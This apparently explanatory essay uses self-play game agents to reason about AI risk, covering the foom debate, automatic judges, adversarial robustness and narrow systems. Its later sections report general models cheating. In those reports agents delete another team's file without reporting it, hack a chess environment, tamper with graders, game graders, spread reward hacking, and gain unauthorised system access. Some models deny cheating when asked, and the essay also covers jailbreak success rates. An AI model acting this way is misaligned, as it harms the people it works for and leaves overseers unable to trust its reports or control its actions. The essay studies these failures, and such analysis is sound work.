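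Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can never find solutions that the base model has no chance of producing. This is correct but may not restrict much, because a language model usually gives even very strange text some tiny probability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played any legal move, and self-play still made it superhuman. Experiments on two small models with limited training can't settle the more important question of whether training can lead step by step to solutions that the base model would practically never find.

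Some evidence suggests that training a model on one subject can let it solve more problems in another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model was trained on puzzles, with no mathematics after pretraining. It could then solve more hard mathematics problems when given many attempts. The proposed explanation is that the puzzles taught it to plan, check its work and go back after a mistake, habits that may have been new to it even though it already knew some mathematics. The result comes from a single starting model, trained on ordinary puzzles instead of through self-play.

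If self-play mainly teaches such habits, models that already have them should gain less. This fits SPIRAL's small gains for models with earlier reasoning or instruction training. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its method uses a search to rank possible moves in games and trains a language model on the results. This raised one average over six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. But Qwen3-8B was already close to the highest scores the tests could measure when the researchers let it reason at length before answering, and it improved in mathematics when they turned that ability off.

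The best-supported explanation for these small models' results is that training helps them use existing knowledge better, although answer format also contributes in base models. More broadly, whether reinforcement learning transfers beyond its training subject and extends what a model can solve was still "actively debated" in October 2026, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

### What pretraining contributes

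SPIRAL trained its model for 400 updates with 128 samples of play each. The total of 51,200 samples is about 1% of the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. SPIRAL's three simple games contain no algebra or geometry, so most of the mathematics the model used to solve competition problems must have come from pretraining.

The gains also depended on the starting model. Absolute Zero improved the overall scores of Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which started with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points. This suggests that self-play relies on skills the model already has, since weaker models should otherwise have had more room to improve.

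*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured this relationship more directly, first in chess and then in mathematics. Models that predicted their pretraining data better also reached higher scores after extensive reinforcement learning. In the mathematics experiment, a one-billion-parameter model also improved faster during reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. The paper describes the mathematics results as early evidence.

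A language model can attempt thousands of different tasks before any self-play begins, because it has been trained on human writing that covers those tasks and its inputs and outputs are general enough to express them. AlphaZero and the Gigaflow policy both started from random weights, and neither could take a written problem as input.

Long self-play could even damage some of that breadth. Wei and colleagues warn that two copies of a model may develop a private language that works better for their task than ordinary English, just as Hanabi agents developed hints that no person would understand. So they recommend self-play for technical skills such as programming, but advise against using it to improve a model's natural language unless the model also keeps training on human text.

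## What do these systems tell us about the risks of more capable AI?

AlphaGo Zero and the agents that followed it are strong evidence that AI can quickly overtake people at a task it can practise in an exact simulator, but much weaker evidence about tasks without one, including most of the tasks that matter for the risks of general AI. The agents' failures are also informative, because a general system can likewise have hidden weaknesses or earn its reward in ways its developers did not want.

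### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the speed of progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake humanity. Yudkowsky thought one AI system able to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable than everyone else, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations, each contributing specialised parts and knowledge.

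Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his view that a single AI project could advance rapidly. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without any of it. A single laboratory had built it from a simple design, without components from a wide market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and no program had needed to redesign itself. If human knowledge and specialised components mattered so little in Go, the need for them might not slow AI down much elsewhere.

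Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he wanted anyone relying on that difference to state the assumption behind it, which is that the real world contains vital facts that took people centuries to collect and that even a very fast AI could not absorb quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it were false.

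Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that beats people at a particular task. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical models better than people can, and none of those tools came close to general intelligence. He and Yudkowsky had debated whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. In his experience, software that solves many problems is a complicated combination of simple tools, so finding one more good tool proves little. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists some of the evidence that could change his mind, including sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance.

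Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the value of human knowledge in Go. The result is much less informative about speed, because AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million simulated games in three days. If each game had been a laboratory experiment lasting one day, finishing in three days would have required running about 1.6 million experiments at once. Better algorithms can reduce that number. Ataraxos needed about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash, but the same reduction here would still leave about 48,000 simultaneous experiments.

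DeepMind's lead was also short. In 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo was beating top professionals using a similar method. This fits Hanson's expectation that others catch up, although a lead of several months could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself.

Language models are a better test because they can do many tasks. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models that used a simple, standard design and a lot of computation, and beat many specialised programs. That supports Yudkowsky's view that general ability doesn't require thousands of separate parts. But these models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge mattered more to them than to AlphaGo Zero.

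Neither Go nor the early language models involved AI doing AI research, which was central to Yudkowsky's original argument. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a direct example, in which the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and violations of privacy. Claude improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' other abilities. This kind of research makes rapid self-improvement more plausible than a Go program could, but higher scores on ten benchmarks don't show how much faster research as a whole is going.

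### Which real tasks have an automatic judge?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, draw a different lesson from the game agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them, because human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They also say that models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve them.

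Human grading also limits what a model can learn. If a grader rewards answers that look good, the model can't learn a good strategy that the grader fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's move 37 shows how this could happen, since a professional commentator thought it was probably a mistake. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after an action, not on an expert's prior opinion of it.

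Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through practice. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the proof came via Claude and uses Lean, which lets a computer check every step. This is excellent evidence that AI can go beyond human knowledge in a subject people have studied for centuries. It doesn't show that experience alone was enough, because Claude first learned from human writing, including a great deal of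 mathematics.

Most tasks have a less reliable judge than Lean:

| Task | Automatic judge | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules | Nothing |
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
| Writing software | Automated tests | Any fault the tests don't cover |
| Making AI models safer | Benchmark scores | Harmful behaviour the benchmarks don't measure |
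| Learning Spanish | Exam results | Whether the student can hold a conversation |

If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three correct answers will pass without being able to sort anything. AI agents look for such shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

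Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems. They propose combining many measurements into a reward and letting the user's feedback adjust the combination. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the agent recommended so much walking that the user felt worse, the user could report it and the reward would change.

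This is sensible for a fitness assistant, but it reintroduces human judgement and works only if the user notices the problem in time. Another of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide levels. It would wait years for some of its rewards, and it could not reset the atmosphere and try again. They suggest that agents could learn a model of the world and plan with it. The agent would then depend on the accuracy of that model, much as a self-play agent depends on the accuracy of its simulator.

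The argument is therefore most convincing for mathematics and for software with thorough tests. The same reasoning applies to some dangerous skills. For example, it is often easy to check automatically whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded, but harder to check whether the attempt was a good idea. AI could become superhuman at such tasks well before anyone has a reliable way to train good judgement about when to do them.

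### Can people rely on a system that is excellent on average?

KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that an AI system can play Go better than any professional and still fall for a trick an amateur could spot. It is reasonable to assume that a person who plays that well wouldn't. Someone who makes the same assumption about an AI system in medicine or engineering may give it responsibilities it can't safely handle.

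Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easiest places to prevent such failures. On average, KataGo plays much better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of moves, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Go also has no fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs, as some other tasks do. Several defences failed even there, so developers can't assume that better average performance and a few simple defences will make other systems reliable.

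"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" sets a three-part standard for reliability. The system should not make disastrous mistakes that a person would avoid, finding an attack should require a lot of computation, and the system should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more computing time per move. The defended versions of KataGo clearly failed the first part and only partly met the other two.

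A common reply is that every useful system fails sometimes, and people can tolerate or catch rare failures. KataGo is a good example of a tolerable risk, because professionals practised with it for years before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, and a wrong evaluation in a practice session does little damage.

Failures are harder to tolerate when somebody benefits from causing them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had the same independent 0.3% chance, they would be more likely than not to succeed within 231 attempts. An attacker who finds a method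 that works may then be able to use it repeatedly, as Kellin Pelrine did against KataGo.

KataGo's own estimates often gave no warning of a failure until it was too late. A separate checker could catch more of these failures. If a system makes a serious error once in 100,000 uses and the checker misses one error in ten, an error goes undetected only once in a million uses. That rate applies only to ordinary use, because an attacker will look for cases that fool both the system and the checker, and two systems trained in similar ways may well fail on the same cases.

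The reply is persuasive where mistakes are reversible, nobody is trying to cause them, and an independent check is available. It is much less persuasive for a system that defends a computer network or controls a weapon, since an opponent will be looking for its weaknesses and one failure may do permanent damage.

### Cheating by general models

Like the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes, general models find unwanted ways to complete their tasks. Gray Swan measures how often this happens by giving 20 models the same 25 scenarios and recording the share of runs in which each model cheats.

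Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. Cheating also includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. These are some of the December 2026 results:

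| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but according to Faisal its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The results compare models on the same 25 scenarios, so they don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday work.

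General models can cheat in ways that a self-play agent can't. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told general models to win at chess against Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. AlphaZero could not have done this because its network could only choose among encoded chess moves. The hide-and-seek agents had more freedom, but they could exploit the simulator only by moving, grabbing and locking things.

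Unlike these game agents, a general model can also know what a grader is and try to please it. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, while stray text in the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

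To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a compact way of writing Python code, called a list comprehension, and the developer's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

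Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader. A model that always followed the developer would have a gap of −100. The test needs two opposite sets of documents because a single set might make comprehensions more common just by mentioning them often.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The gap in the grader's favour generally grew during training. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the later version kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, so the results are evidence about what reinforcement learning can encourage,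 not about how the released o3 behaves.

In Go, trying to earn the reward and trying to win are the same thing. For a general model, trying to earn the reward can differ from trying to do the task well, even if the grader never makes a mistake, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it. AlphaGo Zero had no information about whether a game was for training or for a match, so it couldn't learn to treat the two differently.

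Cheating can also spread between general models without any further training. In Vaid's experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A self-play agent can also learn a bad strategy from its opponents, but only by playing many games and changing its weights.

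During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately removed some safeguards for the evaluations, and in some cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to these security failures and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

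GPT-6.2 Astra's low score suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, but a low score doesn't reliably indicate good intentions. A model optimising for its graders' approval should also score low if it recognises the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from inferring that it is being watched. We also can't assume that models will answer honestly when questioned. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

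### Would narrow systems be safer?

AlphaZero's chess network could not browse the internet, copy itself or make plans about anything except chess. Some researchers have therefore proposed getting the benefits of AI from systems with similar limits.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own long-term goals. Developers could instead provide a large collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might help people develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general agent could, including AI research, while people decided what to build and use. AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go fit this description well.

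Developers have not followed this plan closely. Language models became useful across thousands of tasks because a single network learned from text about all of them, and customers often want an agent that can handle a whole project. Drexler did not claim that general agents were impossible, but their convenience makes it harder to rely on developers choosing not to build them. A collection of limited services could also behave badly as a whole. Vaid's agents show that problems can arise from the way AI systems interact, although they were general models and so are not a direct test of Drexler's proposal.

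Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest risk comes from AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. He would use the law to prevent that combination. A system with only one or two of these properties is easier to control, so he favours powerful tools that lack at least one of them. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman and chose its own moves, but it lacked generality because it could only play Go.

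Aguirre's proposals include strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, and international caps on computing power of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The updates to OpenAI Five's network took about 7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/14,000 of the training cap, so game agents like it would remain legal.

The main practical objection is that governments would have to enforce the limits on companies and countries that expect large benefits from breaking them. A fixed cap would also become less effective as algorithms became more efficient, as the fall in the cost of superhuman Stratego suggests. Another objection is that general systems may achieve things that narrow ones can't. AlphaProof, a narrow system, reached medal standard, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came through a general model. Nobody has shown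 that a narrow system with similar resources couldn't have found it.

Limits on generality would also still allow some dangerous systems, because a weapon doesn't need to understand anything outside its task. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which an AI trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The AI received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have, so the contest overstated its advantage. Even so, it could be dangerous in the right aircraft without any knowledge of politics or language. A narrow system like this is unlikely to seize power, but the people who control it could do a lot of harm with it.

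A system trained on a narrow task can still have broad abilities. The Coder model trained by self-play on programming puzzles also improved at mathematics, because it started with broad knowledge from human text. AlphaZero is limited because it started with no such knowledge and could produce only moves. A developer who wanted the same protection would have to restrict what a system knows and can do, as well as what it practises.

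A general agent can also use narrow systems as tools. The o3 model could not beat Stockfish at chess, but an agent with ordinary access to a computer could run a second copy of Stockfish and play its moves. An agent could likewise use a specialised program to design molecules or find software flaws. The danger of a narrow system therefore depends partly on which people and AI agents can use it.
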